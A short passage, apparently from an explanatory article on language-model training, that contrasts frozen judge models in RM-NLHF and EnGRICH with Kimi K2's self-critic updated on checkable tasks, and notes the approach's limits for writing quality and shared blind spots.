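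### Updating the judge during training

Both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH freeze the judge once policy training begins. In the system Kimi describes for K2, the critic changes along with the policy. K2 acts as its own critic, evaluating its responses to open-ended tasks against written criteria. The system trains the critic on the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, so that its judgment keeps up with the policy.

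In RM-NLHF, the frozen model's accuracy declined as the judge changed, which gives some support for this approach. However, checkable tasks can correct only some of a critic's mistakes. They can teach it to notice a faulty argument, but might not correct a preference for ornate prose, since that might never affect a mathematics result. Using the same model as policy and critic could also leave them with the same blind spots. K2's headline results are for coding and tool use, so they don't show how much the updated critic improved K2's writing.
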